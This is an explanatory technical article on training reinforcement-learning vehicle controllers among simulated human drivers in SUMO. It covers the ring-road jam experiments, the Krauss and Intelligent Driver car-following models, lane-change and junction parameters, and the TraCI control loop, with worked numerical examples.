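# Training learned vehicles among simulated human drivers in SUMO

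## Mixed traffic, simulation and reinforcement learning: the background

Mixed traffic, also called mixed autonomy, is traffic in which people drive some of the vehicles and automated controllers drive the others. It already exists, though automated vehicles are a small minority. Waymo, the robotaxi company, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, as DiMauro reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). People drive hundreds of millions of vehicles, so an automated car will mostly have human drivers around it for years to come.

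Research has dealt more often with the start and end of the transition to automated driving than with the mixed traffic in between. *Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) describes one body of work on automated cars too few to affect the surrounding traffic, and another on roads where every car is automated and the problem is mainly coordination. In mixed traffic, a controller senses only part of the traffic, commands only a few of the vehicles, and has to deal with people whose behaviour nobody can specify exactly. It is also uncertain whether automation would save fuel overall. *Flow* cites an estimate that automated fleets could cut fuel consumption in the United States by as much as 40% or raise it by as much as 100%.

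Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, is one way to produce a controller for these conditions. It needs a lot of practice, and Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) write of millions of interactions with the environment in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*. At ten decisions a second, ten million decisions take about 278 hours of driving, and the controller behaves almost at random in the early hours. On a public road, it would collide with people who never agreed to take part, and any change to the design could mean starting the training again. Researchers therefore train such controllers in traffic simulations.

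### Microscopic simulation and SUMO

A microscopic simulation moves each vehicle separately, step by step. A macroscopic simulation treats traffic as a fluid, so it has no individual cars for a controller to drive. Sub-microscopic models are more detailed than microscopic ones but take longer to compute, which limits the size of the road network, according to SUMO's *Traffic Simulations*.

SUMO, short for Simulation of Urban MObility, is an open-source microscopic simulator from the German Aerospace Center. According to SUMO's own overview, development started in 2000. Most accounts say it was released as open source in 2001, though the Eclipse Foundation's *Simulation of Urban MObility* gives 2002. The developers opened the code because many earlier open simulators came out of student theses and lost their support afterwards, and because researchers who each built their own simulator could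 hardly compare results. SUMO has been an Eclipse Foundation project since 2017. The latest release in its *ChangeLog* is version 1.28.0, dated 8 October 2026.

In SUMO, a vehicle can be at any point along a lane, and time advances in fixed steps. A simulated driver is a car-following model, a formula that sets a car's speed or acceleration at each step from its current speed, the gap ahead and the speed of the vehicle ahead. The vehicles that are not being trained make up the background traffic. Simulations are deterministic by default, so the same inputs produce the same run, and a researcher who wants a learner to meet varied traffic has to add randomness.

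Speed is a large part of SUMO's appeal. Its developers report up to 100,000 vehicle updates a second on a 1 GHz machine. Simulating 22 cars for five minutes in steps of a tenth of a second requires 66,000 updates, which would take under a second at that rate, not counting the time spent on learning.

According to SUMO's *From 30.000 feet*, a simulation requires a road network and a set of routes. The network consists of streets, which SUMO calls edges, with their lanes, junctions, right-of-way rules and any traffic lights. Researchers can generate an abstract network or import a real one from OpenStreetMap. A route is a list of edges that a vehicle drives along. Users can instead give only a start and a destination, and the simulator finds the fastest path under the traffic conditions at departure.

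The routes file also holds the demand, meaning which vehicles set out and when. A user can define vehicles singly or as a flow, for example 23 vehicles entering during the first 100 seconds, at equal or random intervals. Each vehicle has a type. In the standard example in SUMO's *Definition of Vehicles, Vehicle Types, and Routes*, the car is 5 metres long, accelerates at up to 2.6 m/s² and brakes at up to 4.5 m/s². These limits reflect how people drive more than what the car can do. The developers point out that a Jaguar owner probably does not accelerate to 100 km/h in five seconds in town. The type also specifies the car-following model, so the same short definition contains both the car's length and the assumptions about human behaviour.

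SUMO fills in a default for any setting the user leaves out, and these defaults can change between versions. By default, vehicles used to enter the network at a standstill in the rightmost lane open to them. Version 1.27.0, which Banse announced in *Eclipse SUMO 1.27.0 Is Now Available!* (2026), inserts them at the average speed on the lane and chooses the lane differently. As a result, many more vehicles can enter, especially on roads with several lanes. An old file run on the new version may therefore produce different traffic unless it sets these values explicitly.

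### Reinforcement learning, with one car behind another

Suppose a car is following another along a single lane, and its controller chooses ten times a second how hard to accelerate or brake. In reinforcement learning, the controller receives a score for what happens after each choice, and training adjusts the controller so that its scores rise, without anyone supplying the right choices.

A controller's observation is the information it receives at each moment. The follower may need only its own speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference between the two speeds, and Wu and colleagues gave their learned car exactly these three numbers. The controller's action is the acceleration it chooses. Its policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. A learned vehicle is one whose policy was trained by reinforcement learning. An episode is one run of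 the simulation from start to finish, after which the simulator resets the cars. In Wu and colleagues' best-known task, an episode lasts 300 seconds. A human-driver formula controls every car, including the learned one, for the first 75 seconds, so that congestion has formed by the time the policy takes over.

The score for a single step is the reward, and its design takes care. Reward for speed alone, with no penalty for a crash, produces a car that tailgates. A penalty for collisions with no reward for progress produces one that stands still. Wu and colleagues combined two quantities, the average speed of all the vehicles on the road and a penalty for the learned car's acceleration. Training then looks for the network weights, written θ, that make the expected total as large as possible:

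J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps up to the last step T, and E is the average over the runs the policy produces. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds ahead has 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward forty seconds ahead has less than 2%.

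Policy gradient methods, the family that Wu and colleagues use, search for these weights by sampling. The policy assigns probabilities to a range of possible accelerations, and the program draws one. Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the leader brakes to a stop at 3 m/s². In one episode the follower brakes at about 1 m/s² and hits the leader. In another it brakes at 3 m/s² from the same moment and stops still 20 metres behind. The update shifts the weights so that firm braking becomes more likely when the car ahead slows down. After very many such comparisons, the policy has a usable rule for following.

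A reinforcement learner needs no equations of traffic, only a simulator that returns the next situation and the reward. Wu and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly for this reason, since mixed traffic is often too complicated to fit into a single mathematical framework. It also avoids a weakness of the main alternative, imitation learning, in which a network copies recorded human driving. Human driving produces jams, so a perfect copy would too.

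Formally, the problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor and a time limit. The state of a traffic simulation includes the position and speed of every car. The follower observes only a small part of it, so researchers add a set of possible observations and their probabilities, which makes the process partially observable. Two situations may have the same gap and the same two speeds, even though in one of them a car further ahead has just braked hard. A policy that uses only the current observation must treat them alike. A network with memory can sometimes use the preceding seconds to tell them apart. Wu and colleagues tested networks with and without memory.

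When several vehicles learn at once, each one keeps changing the environment of the others, as Rahmani and colleagues note of agents that train independently. For example, if a follower adapts to a leader that brakes late and hard, and the leader then learns to brake early and gently, part of the follower's experience no longer matches how the leader drives. A single controller for all the learned vehicles removes this problem, but it requires much more computation as the number of vehicles grows, and it is poorly suited to roads on which cars make their own decisions. A common compromise is to give every learned vehicle a copy of the same policy, which it applies to its own observations. Credit can also be hard to assign. If the reward is the average speed of all traffic, for instance, a rise in it does not show which car's action helped.

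### The ring experiment

The most common test in this field began as an experiment with human drivers. In March 2008, the physicist Yuki Sugiyama of Nagoya University and colleagues published a study in which they put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round. According to *An accident?* (Institute of Physics, 2008), they asked the drivers to go round steadily at 30 km/h. The cars started evenly spaced and flowed freely at first, but small variations in speed grew. When one driver eased off, the driver behind braked a little more, and eventually some of the cars briefly stopped. The cluster of stopped cars moved backwards around the circle while the cars themselves drove forwards. Such a band of slow or stopped traffic is called a stop-and-go wave, and the growth of a small disturbance as it passes from car to car is called string instability.

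The circle had no junction, lane closure or other bottleneck. Some traffic engineers held that every jam comes from a bottleneck, even if nobody has found it. The experiment gave direct evidence that drivers can create a jam without one if the road is full enough.

The same group ran a larger experiment to find the density at which jams form, reported in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013). They had 52 students take turns driving between 10 and 40 identical cars around a 314-metre circle in an indoor baseball stadium. Traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars, and jams appeared from 28 cars. The threshold was therefore between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre, below the density of about 96 in the 2008 experiment with 22 cars. The threshold on real expressways is near 25 cars per kilometre, which is consistent with this result because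 traffic there moves about three times as fast and needs about three times the spacing. In one session the wave moved backwards at about 20 km/h, roughly the speed of waves on expressways.

The stadium sessions ran over two days. On the first day, variations in speed did not increase with the number of cars, even with 40 on the circle. Tadaki and colleagues attributed this to the drivers' extreme caution and left that day's runs, except the warm-ups, out of their analysis. The same circle can therefore jam or stay smooth depending on how people choose to drive.

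Researchers who train controllers adopted the ring partly because it is small, takes little computation to simulate, and lets the length of the track alone set the density. Only the cars' behaviour can cause or clear a jam, so if the wave disappears when one of the 22 cars changes how it drives, that change is the cause. When Wu and colleagues let a standard car-following model drive all 22 cars, jams formed much as they had with human drivers, which gave them a baseline. The same model also gives two approximate limits for judging a controller: the average speed when waves persist, and the higher speed that every car could hold if all moved evenly.

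The task is small but hard. A wave moving backwards at 20 km/h takes about forty seconds to go round a 230 metre circle, so one car's braking affects the others over hundreds of steps. Stern and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a real automated car among human drivers, which gave the simulations a physical counterpart. *DRIFT* (2026), which presents a method for generating mixed traffic, still includes the ring among its tests. Success on the ring is limited evidence, since it has no lane changes and no traffic joining or leaving.

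### Three uses of the same simulator

Papers that train automated vehicles in simulated traffic can have quite different aims, so their results may not be comparable.

Much of the work in SUMO uses learned vehicles to smooth the whole traffic stream, and measures success by the speed or fuel use of all vehicles, including those with human drivers. A learned car may do well by this measure if it leaves a large gap and drives more slowly than its passengers would like. Rahmani and colleagues recommend simulators such as SUMO for studying whole networks and how results change with the percentage of vehicles that are learned.

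Other researchers want one car to drive safely and competently among others. They typically reward the car for progress towards a destination, keeping to the lane, avoiding collisions and comfort, and they often compare the result with a human driver. According to Rahmani and colleagues, most reinforcement learning for driving focuses on this single-car problem. Success at it doesn't show how the car affects congestion, because a car that never crashes may still pass on every traffic wave it meets, or make it worse.

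Route choice is a separate problem, in which a vehicle decides which streets to take, perhaps once per journey, and the reward is usually travel time. The Eclipse Foundation lists the effect of autonomous route choice on a whole network among SUMO's applications. Braking and gaps matter mainly through the delays they cause on each street. The simulation has to model realistically how the other drivers choose their roads and how they respond when automated cars crowd onto a quicker one.

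In all three kinds of work, a policy learns to deal with the simulator's drivers, however unrealistic they are. If every simulated leader brakes gently and every simulated follower reacts without delay, training favours a policy that exploits both facts. Real people do neither, but the policy's score in the simulator will not reflect that. Rahmani and colleagues find that rule-based models of the kind SUMO uses reproduce important features of traffic as a whole but struggle with the variety of individual drivers and the way people adapt. In the stadium experiment, for example, a model fitted to the cautious students of the first day might produce no waves for a policy to learn from, while a model fitted to the same students a day later would produce a jam.

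## Specifying the human drivers in SUMO

Users setting up mixed traffic in SUMO have to decide how the simulated drivers follow the car ahead, change lanes and cross junctions, and how much they differ from one another. By default, drivers use the Krauss car-following model and the LC2013 lane-changing model, and make one decision a second. SUMO's documentation lists sixteen car-following models, four of them marked as unfinished or undocumented. Reinforcement learning studies often replace Krauss with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

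### The Krauss model

Stefan Krauß developed this model in the late 1990s. Its drivers go as fast as they can while still being able to stop if the car ahead brakes. Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO’s Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, start from a rule familiar from driving lessons. The follower's braking distance, plus the distance it covers before it reacts, must not exceed the leader's braking distance plus the gap:

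v²/(2b) + vτ ≤ V²/(2b) + g

Here v is the follower's speed, V the leader's speed, g the gap, b the braking deceleration and τ (tau) the reaction time. Solving for v requires a square root, which was slow to compute in the 1990s, so Krauß used an approximation:

v_safe = V + (g − Vτ) / ((v + V)/(2b) + τ)

Suppose the gap is 20 m, the leader drives at 10 m/s, the follower drives at 15 m/s, both brake at 4.5 m/s² and the reaction time is 1 s. The leader's speed times the reaction time is 10 m, which leaves 10 m of the gap. The denominator is 25/9 + 1, or 3.78 s. The safe speed is 10 + 10/3.78, about 12.6 m/s, so the follower slows by 2.4 m/s over the next second.

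The driver then takes the lowest of three speeds: the safe speed, the car's maximum speed and the speed it could reach by accelerating fully for one step. To represent imperfect driving, the model subtracts a random amount between zero and σ × (maximum acceleration) × (step length) from this speed. The imperfection parameter σ (sigma) ranges from 0, for perfect driving, to 1, and defaults to 0.5. With the default acceleration of 2.6 m/s² and one-second steps, the follower in the example ends up between 11.3 and 12.6 m/s.

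SUMO's current version keeps the idea but computes the safe speed differently. According to Erdmann and Wagner, early versions used the exact solution with the square root, which gives 12.8 m/s in the example, and set no limit on emergency braking. When the developers limited braking to b, cars began to collide, because the formula assumes smooth braking while the simulator moves cars in discrete steps. The developers therefore rewrote the calculation for discrete steps. With one-second steps, a leader braking from 10 m/s covers 5.5 m and then 1 m before it stops, so the follower has 26.5 m in which to stop. The highest speed from which it can do so is 13.3 m/s. The original model is still available as KraussOrig1.

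A second change covers followers that can brake harder than their leaders. The original rule lets such a follower brake so late that it passes through the leader on the way to a safe stopping place. SUMO avoids this by having the follower assume that the leader brakes at least as hard as the follower can. The developers also added an emergency deceleration, 9 m/s² for passenger cars, as a physical limit beyond the normal 4.5 m/s². According to *krauss model*, a message on SUMO's mailing list, the simulator subtracts the minimum standing gap before it passes the distance to the model. With the default minimum of 2.5 m, the 20 m in the example corresponds to 22.5 m between bumpers.

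Krauß proved that his approximate model cannot produce a crash if the time step is no longer than τ, the follower's brakes are no better than the leader's, and the cars start in a safe state. An insertion or a lane change can break the last condition, so SUMO checks both separately. Most of SUMO's other car-following models use the same safety code.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced the IDM in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000) and compared it with data from German motorways. By changing one parameter to represent lane closures, intersections and hills, they reproduced every kind of congestion they had observed, at least qualitatively. According to *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the paper had 3,458 citations by May 2025, making the IDM the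 most cited classic car-following model.

The IDM sets an acceleration directly:

dv/dt = a [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)² ]

s\* = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)))

The first two terms in the square brackets describe a driver on an empty road, who accelerates at a rate of up to a and eases off near the desired speed v₀. The exponent δ controls how late the easing off begins. The last term compares the actual gap s with a desired gap s\*, which is the sum of a standing gap s₀, a distance that grows with speed through the time gap T, and an extra distance for closing in on a slower car. b is a comfortable braking rate.

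*The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* defines Δv as the approach rate, the driver's own speed minus the leader's, which is positive when the gap is shrinking. Wu and colleagues print the formula with the rate of change of the gap in place of Δv, which has the opposite sign. As printed, their formula increases the driver's desired gap when the leader is pulling away and reduces it when the driver is closing in, so it is worth checking the sign before copying the equation into code.

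Wu and colleagues use v₀ = 30 m/s, T = 1 s, a = 1 m/s², b = 1.5 m/s², δ = 4 and s₀ = 2 m. In the situation from the Krauss example, the desired gap is 2 + 15 + 30.6 = 47.6 m, but the actual gap is 20 m. The formula gives a deceleration of 4.7 m/s², about three times the "comfortable" rate and twice what the Krauss driver needed. If both cars drove at 15 m/s, the desired gap would be 17 m and the IDM driver would accelerate slightly. Krauss and IDM drivers will therefore react quite differently to a learned car that cuts in sharply.

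IDM drivers brake hard enough to avoid collisions as long as the braking required is physically possible. Zhou and colleagues therefore conclude that the IDM, like any other collision-free model, is unsuitable for evaluating safety.

### Why steady traffic on the ring turns into a wave

The formula also shows whether a set of IDM drivers will produce stop-and-go waves. Take a 260 m ring with 22 cars, each 5 m long. The cars occupy 110 m, which leaves 150 m of empty road, or 6.82 m per gap. In steady flow nobody accelerates and Δv is zero, so the first formula becomes

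((2 + v)/6.82)² = 1 − (v/30)⁴

The solution is v = 4.82 m/s, or about 17 km/h. If every car held exactly this speed and gap, the traffic would circulate forever.

The next step is to disturb it slightly. Let x be the difference between a driver's gap and the steady gap, y the difference between the driver's speed and the steady speed, and z the same difference for the leader's speed. For small disturbances, a straight-line approximation replaces the full formula, as in *Integrated Analysis of Coarse-Grained Guidance for Traffic Flow Stability* (2023):

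dx/dt = z − y

dy/dt = k₁x − k₂y + k₃z

The constant k₁ measures how strongly the driver reacts to the gap, and k₃ how strongly to its rate of change. The constant k₂ is k₃ plus the driver's reaction to their own speed. Differentiating the IDM at the steady state gives

- k₁ = 2a(s\*)²/s³ = 0.293
- k₃ = av s\*/(s²√(ab)) = 0.577
- k₂ = k₃ + a(4v³/v₀⁴ + 2Ts\*/s²) = 0.870

Now let the leader's speed oscillate gently with angular frequency ω. The follower's speed oscillates too, and the square of its amplitude relative to the leader's is

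(k₁² + k₃²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + k₂²ω²)

If this ratio is above 1 at any frequency, the line of cars is string unstable. Subtracting the top from the bottom gives ω²(ω² + k₂² − k₃² − 2k₁). The disturbance therefore shrinks at every frequency only if k₂² − k₃² is at least 2k₁. On this ring k₂² − k₃² is 0.425 and 2k₁ is 0.586, so slow oscillations grow. The oscillation that grows most has a period of about 24 seconds. Each driver enlarges it by about 3%, so after 22 drivers it has almost doubled.

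On a closed ring, a wave pattern can persist only if it repeats a whole number of times around the circle. Solving the same equations for each such pattern shows that a single wave grows, doubling about every 34 seconds, and that patterns with two or more waves die out. The growing wave travels backwards along the road at about 18 km/h, close to the 20 km/h measured among human drivers in the baseball stadium. Over the 75-second warm-up that Wu and colleagues use, a small disturbance would grow about 4.5-fold. Random noise in the drivers' accelerations causes the first disturbance and keeps adding more. The paper gives the size of this noise as 0.2 in the text and 2 in the parameter table, so anyone replicating the work has to choose one. The linear calculation holds only while the wave is small. Later the growth levels off, leaving a stop-and-go wave of constant size.

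Whether traffic is unstable depends on the parameters. *System-size dependence of a jam-absorption driving strategy to remove traffic jam* (2021) finds that a string of traffic following a variant of the IDM is unstable at every speed between standstill and the desired speed. In *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026), Fang, Zheng and colleagues fitted their parameters to recordings from German motorways, and these parameters give the opposite result. The table compares three sets of values. Its last row comes from the calculation above, with a desired speed of 30 m/s for SUMO's defaults.

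| Parameter | SUMO's name | Wu and colleagues | SUMO's default car | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed v₀ | speed limit × speedFactor | 30 m/s | depends on the road | 36.1 m/s |
| Time gap T | tau | 1 s | 1 s | 1.5 s |
| Maximum acceleration a | accel | 1 m/s² | 2.6 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Comfortable braking b | decel | 1.5 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Exponent δ | delta | 4 | 4 | 4 |
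| Standing gap s₀ | minGap | 2 m | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| Small wave on the 260 m ring | | doubles in 34 s | doubles in about 100 s | dies out |

With Fang and colleagues' values, small disturbances die out at every speed up to the desired speed. A learner in this traffic encounters slow cars, lane changes and any emergency stops the researchers script, but no waves that grow from ordinary car-following. This does not invalidate their result, because they aimed to train one car to drive well, but the same traffic would be useless for studying wave smoothing.

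### Changing lanes

SUMO's default lane-changing model, LC2013, gives drivers four motives for changing lanes. Strategic changes take the car to a lane from which it can continue its route, and cooperative changes make room for others. Drivers also change lanes to gain speed, and they return to the right lane where the rules require it. A separate parameter scales each motive, so a user can create a driver who overtakes eagerly and never makes room. Another parameter, lcAssertive, divides the gap a driver requires in the target lane, so a driver with a value of 2 accepts half the usual gap.

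The lane-changing model uses the car-following model to judge whether a gap is acceptable. According to SUMO's documentation, the default IDM parameters make drivers very conservative about gaps. Switching the background traffic from Krauss to the IDM therefore alters lane changing even if the user leaves the lane-changing parameters unchanged.

By default, cars drive along the centre of their lane and jump to the next lane in a single step. Specifying a lateral resolution activates SUMO's sublane model, which divides lanes into narrower strips so that cars can drift to one side or take several seconds to change lanes. *Multi-lane Cruising Using Hierarchical Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaee, Yadmellat et al., 2021) used this model because its learned car could steer around small obstacles within its lane. If every other car had kept to the exact centre, the learned car would have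 had little practice with partly blocked lanes.

Many papers on learned vehicles use a different lane-changing model, MOBIL, short for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes". It calculates accelerations with a car-following model, usually the IDM, before and after an imagined lane change. A safety rule forbids the change if the new follower would have to brake harder than a set limit. The driver then changes lanes if

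(own gain) + p × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

where each gain is a change in acceleration and p is the politeness. A driver with p = 0 considers only their own advantage. Fang and colleagues use p = 0.1, a threshold of 0.3 m/s² and a braking limit of 4 m/s². Suppose a change would let the driver accelerate 0.5 m/s² more, cost the new follower 1.5 m/s² and give the old follower 0.2 m/s². The sum is 0.5 − 0.13 = 0.37, so the driver pulls out. With p = 0.5 the sum would be −0.15 and the driver would stay.

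Fang and colleagues describe MOBIL as SUMO's built-in lane-changing model, but the documentation lists only LC2013, the sublane model SL2015 and an older model, DK2008. To use MOBIL, a researcher has to program it outside SUMO and send its decisions to the simulator. The paper does not mention doing this, so its background drivers may have followed LC2013, which has no politeness parameter like MOBIL's.

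### Junctions

The road network specifies who has right of way, and a driver on the minor road waits for a gap. The default driver keeps at least one second between passing the conflict point and the arrival of a car with priority. How far a driver will inconvenience others depends on their impatience, a number from 0 to 1:

impatience = base value + waiting time / 180 s

SUMO limits the result to between 0 and 1. At 0, a driver makes only manoeuvres that force nobody else to slow down. At 1, the driver takes any gap that avoids a collision, even if another car has to brake as hard as it can. A driver with a base value of 0 reaches 0.5 after waiting 90 seconds. A learned car on the main road will therefore meet more drivers pulling out in front of it when the side roads are congested. Setting impatience to "off" removes this effect.

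Other parameters, all inactive by default, make drivers break traffic rules. A driver can run a light that turned red less than a given number of seconds ago or, after waiting long enough, enter a junction that is not clear. jmIgnoreFoeProb sets the probability that a driver ignores a vehicle with right of way. SUMO repeats this random check at every step, so its effect depends on the step length. At a probability of 0.1, the chance that a driver ignores the other vehicle at least once in a given second is 10% with one-second steps and 65% with steps of a tenth of a second.

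### Variation between drivers

If all drivers wanted the same speed, the gaps between them would hardly change for long stretches. SUMO therefore gives each driver a speed factor, which is multiplied by the speed limit to get the driver's desired speed. For passenger cars the factor has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 95% of drivers want to drive at 80% to 120% of the limit. Versions before 1.0.0 did not have this variation, which affects comparisons with old results.

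Users can also define several vehicle types and have SUMO draw from them with given probabilities. A tool included with SUMO generates large sets of types in which several parameters vary independently. This feature is old, but Erdmann and Wagner note that some papers still present it as their main innovation. They also point out that only the mix of drivers is random. Once SUMO has drawn the drivers, each responds to the same situation in the same way every time, unless the model adds noise while they drive.

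Recent studies define driver types differently. In *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained cars on two- to four-lane roads among three types of IDM drivers. Their standard mix contains 20% aggressive, 60% normal and 20% cautious drivers. They also used two other mixes, one with 60% aggressive drivers and one with 60% cautious drivers. Aggressive drivers have an imperfection σ of 0.8 and a standing gap of 1.6 m, normal drivers 0.5 and 2 m, and cautious drivers 0.25 and 2.6 m.

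According to SUMO's documentation, the IDM does not use σ, which belongs to the Krauss models and one other model. If so, the three driver types differ only in their standing gap, which averages 1.82 m in the mostly aggressive mix and 2.32 m in the mostly cautious one. Yet Cheng and colleagues report that the average travel time of their learned cars rose from 11.4 time steps in mostly cautious traffic to 20.9 in mostly aggressive traffic. A half-metre difference in standing gap is unlikely to have caused this increase, so another difference between the runs probably contributed. The experiment therefore gives little information about how the controller copes with aggressive drivers. A researcher can produce drivers who follow closely and accelerate hard by varying T, a and the speed factor, all of which affect the IDM.

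Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the time gap T to represent driving style. The IDM simulates the human drivers, and the learned cars receive T as an input, so one policy can drive aggressively or cautiously. They report that replacing all human drivers with learned cars raised road capacity by about 7.5%. Changing the time gap alone can have a larger effect. With Wu and colleagues' other parameters and cars 5 m long, a lane moving steadily at 15 m/s carries about 2,400 IDM cars an hour if T is 1 s and about 1,780 if it is 1.5 s. A capacity gain of a few per cent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the time gaps of both the human drivers and the learned cars.

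Fang and colleagues gave all their background drivers the same IDM values, although they criticise earlier work for overlooking the diversity of drivers. Studies of route choice also need a model of how drivers choose their routes. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for learned routing, uses the IDM for movement along the road and a separate model for route choice, in which drivers revise their expected travel times after each day's trip and take the route that seems best.

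### Time step and integration method

SUMO's default step is 1 s, and drivers can react at every step. Shortening the step to 0.1 s, as Wu and colleagues do, makes movement smoother but also makes drivers react ten times as fast. SUMO's *Car-Following-Models* recommends considering the actionStepLength setting, which makes drivers decide less often than the simulator moves them. With a step of 0.1 s and an action step of 1 s, a driver chooses an acceleration once a second.

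The action step in SUMO only approximates a human reaction time. A person who takes a second to react acts on what they saw a second ago. A SUMO driver with a one-second action step makes a new decision only once a second, using the situation from the last simulation step, a tenth of a second earlier. Its delay therefore depends on when an event falls within the second, and is shorter on average than a person's.

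The random imperfection in the Krauss model also depends on the step length. With one-second steps and default values, a single draw lowers a vehicle's speed by up to 1.3 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.38 m/s. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the variations in ten smaller draws largely cancel out over a second, and the standard deviation of their sum is about 0.12 m/s. Drivers who looked erratic therefore become fairly steady, even though σ is unchanged. SUMO's sigmaStep parameter can keep the interval between draws fixed.

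The integration method determines how a new speed becomes a new position. SUMO's default, the Euler method, moves the car at its new speed for the whole step. The ballistic method uses the average of the old and new speeds, which corresponds to constant acceleration. If a car brakes from 15 to 10.5 m/s in a single one-second step, it advances 10.5 m under Euler and 12.75 m under ballistic. With ten steps of 0.1 s, the difference shrinks to about 0.2 m. The ballistic method is more accurate, but it needs special treatment of cars that stop partway through a step and its own safe-speed formula, which gives 12.5 m/s in the Krauss example. A policy trained under one method can therefore face slightly different drivers and braking distances under the other, so papers should report the method along with the step length.

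### What the models leave out

Even with careful settings, the Krauss model and the IDM describe a driver who always watches the car ahead, measures its distance and speed exactly, and never looks past it. Real drivers misjudge speeds and glance at their phones, but they also see brake lights three cars ahead and slow down early. SUMO lets the user add some of these behaviors, as the table shows.

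| Human behaviour | Default simulated driver | What the user can change | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting late | Reacts at every step | actionStepLength, or a reaction interval in the extended IDM | Action on old information |
| Misjudging gaps and speeds | Has exact values | Perception errors, through an additional device or the extended IDM | Measurements of real errors |
| Looking away | Always attentive | Drivers can ignore chosen vehicles for part of a run | A model of when attention lapses |
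| Negotiating by small movements | Keeps to the lane centre and waits its turn | Sublane model, with willingness to push sideways | An understanding of movements as signals |
| Breaking rules | Exceeds the speed limit but gives way and stops at red lights | Junction parameters, overtaking on the right | Realistic rates and reasons |
| Crashing | Almost never crashes | Short time gaps, perception errors, misjudged braking by the leader | Realistic crash frequencies |

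The extended IDM, which SUMO calls EIDM, provides the most human driving behavior of any single setting. Its drivers misjudge the gap and the leader's speed, and each error persists for about ten seconds, as a person's misjudgment might, instead of changing at random from step to step. They normally reconsider their acceleration every half second, but sooner in critical situations. The model also limits how abruptly acceleration can change. The parameter list includes an option for looking several cars ahead, marked as not yet integrated.

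An additional device for the Krauss model introduces errors into the gap and the leader's speed before the driver calculates the safe speed. Erdmann and Wagner are cautious about it because almost nobody can measure the size of such errors directly. Researchers can record how a driver reacts, but not what the driver perceived. A user who activates the device has to guess their size or adjust them until the resulting traffic looks right.

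Negotiation is harder to add. At a busy merge, a driver may edge towards the next lane to see whether the car behind will yield, and the driver behind may close the gap to refuse. With the sublane model, SUMO's drivers can encroach on a neighbour's space, and at junctions they can creep towards a conflict point behind a crossing car. The other simulated drivers respond to the space this takes up but don't model the intent behind it. A learned car can therefore learn that pushing in works without learning when a human driver would refuse to yield.

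The lack of crashes affects training most directly. Following drivers brake in time for almost anything a learned car does, if physically possible, so the learner may face little penalty for reckless merging. Erdmann and Wagner consider crashes caused by deliberate settings useful because they widen the range of situations a simulation can contain. They name three ways to produce rear-end crashes with the Krauss model: a τ shorter than the time step, perception errors, and a false value for how hard the leader can brake. The third works only if the vehicles differ in their braking. These settings make dangerous situations possible, but Erdmann and Wagner think that turning them into a model of real accident risk would take considerable further work.

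## Connecting learning agents to SUMO

SUMO simulates traffic but does not include reinforcement learning. The policy runs in a separate program, usually written in Python, which reads the traffic state and sends commands to the learned cars during the simulation. The two programs communicate through SUMO's Traffic Control Interface (TraCI). According to SUMO's *TraCI* documentation, the simulator acts as a server that loads the scenario, waits for the outside program to connect, and then advances only when that program requests the next step.

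### One step of the loop

Suppose a learned car drives at 15 m/s, 20 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, and the simulation uses steps of 0.1 s. Each step runs as follows.

1. The program reads the vehicles' positions and speeds as they stood at the end of the previous step.
2. It builds the observation. For a policy like that of Wu and colleagues, this consists of the car's own speed (15 m/s), the gap (20 m) and the speed difference (5 m/s).
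3. The policy turns the observation into probabilities for different accelerations, and the program draws one, say −2 m/s².
4. The program converts the acceleration into a speed, 15 − 2 × 0.1 = 14.8 m/s, because TraCI's basic driving command, setSpeed, takes a speed.
5. It sends the command and calls simulationStep.
6. SUMO calculates a new speed for every vehicle, uses the commanded speed for the learned car if its safety checks allow it, and moves everyone. With the default Euler method, the learned car advances 1.48 m.
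7. The program reads the new state, computes the reward, for example the average speed of all cars minus a penalty for acceleration, and passes it to the learning algorithm with the next observation.

SUMO's *Change Vehicle State* sets out the order in which commands and movements take effect. All drivers decide from the state at the end of the previous step, so the car behind the learned one cannot react to its braking until the next step. This delay hardly matters with steps of 0.1 s, but with the default one-second steps, a follower at 15 m/s covers 15 m before it reacts.

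A commanded speed stays in force until the program sends another, or sends −1 to return the car to its car-following model. If the policy acts less often than SUMO moves the cars, the car's acceleration can differ from the one the policy chose. For example, if a policy that acts once a second chooses −2 m/s² for a car travelling at 15 m/s, the program sends a speed of 13 m/s at the start of that second. The car brakes as hard as the checks allow, reaches 13 m/s within about half a second and then holds it. The commands slowDown and setAcceleration take a duration, so they can spread the braking over the whole second.

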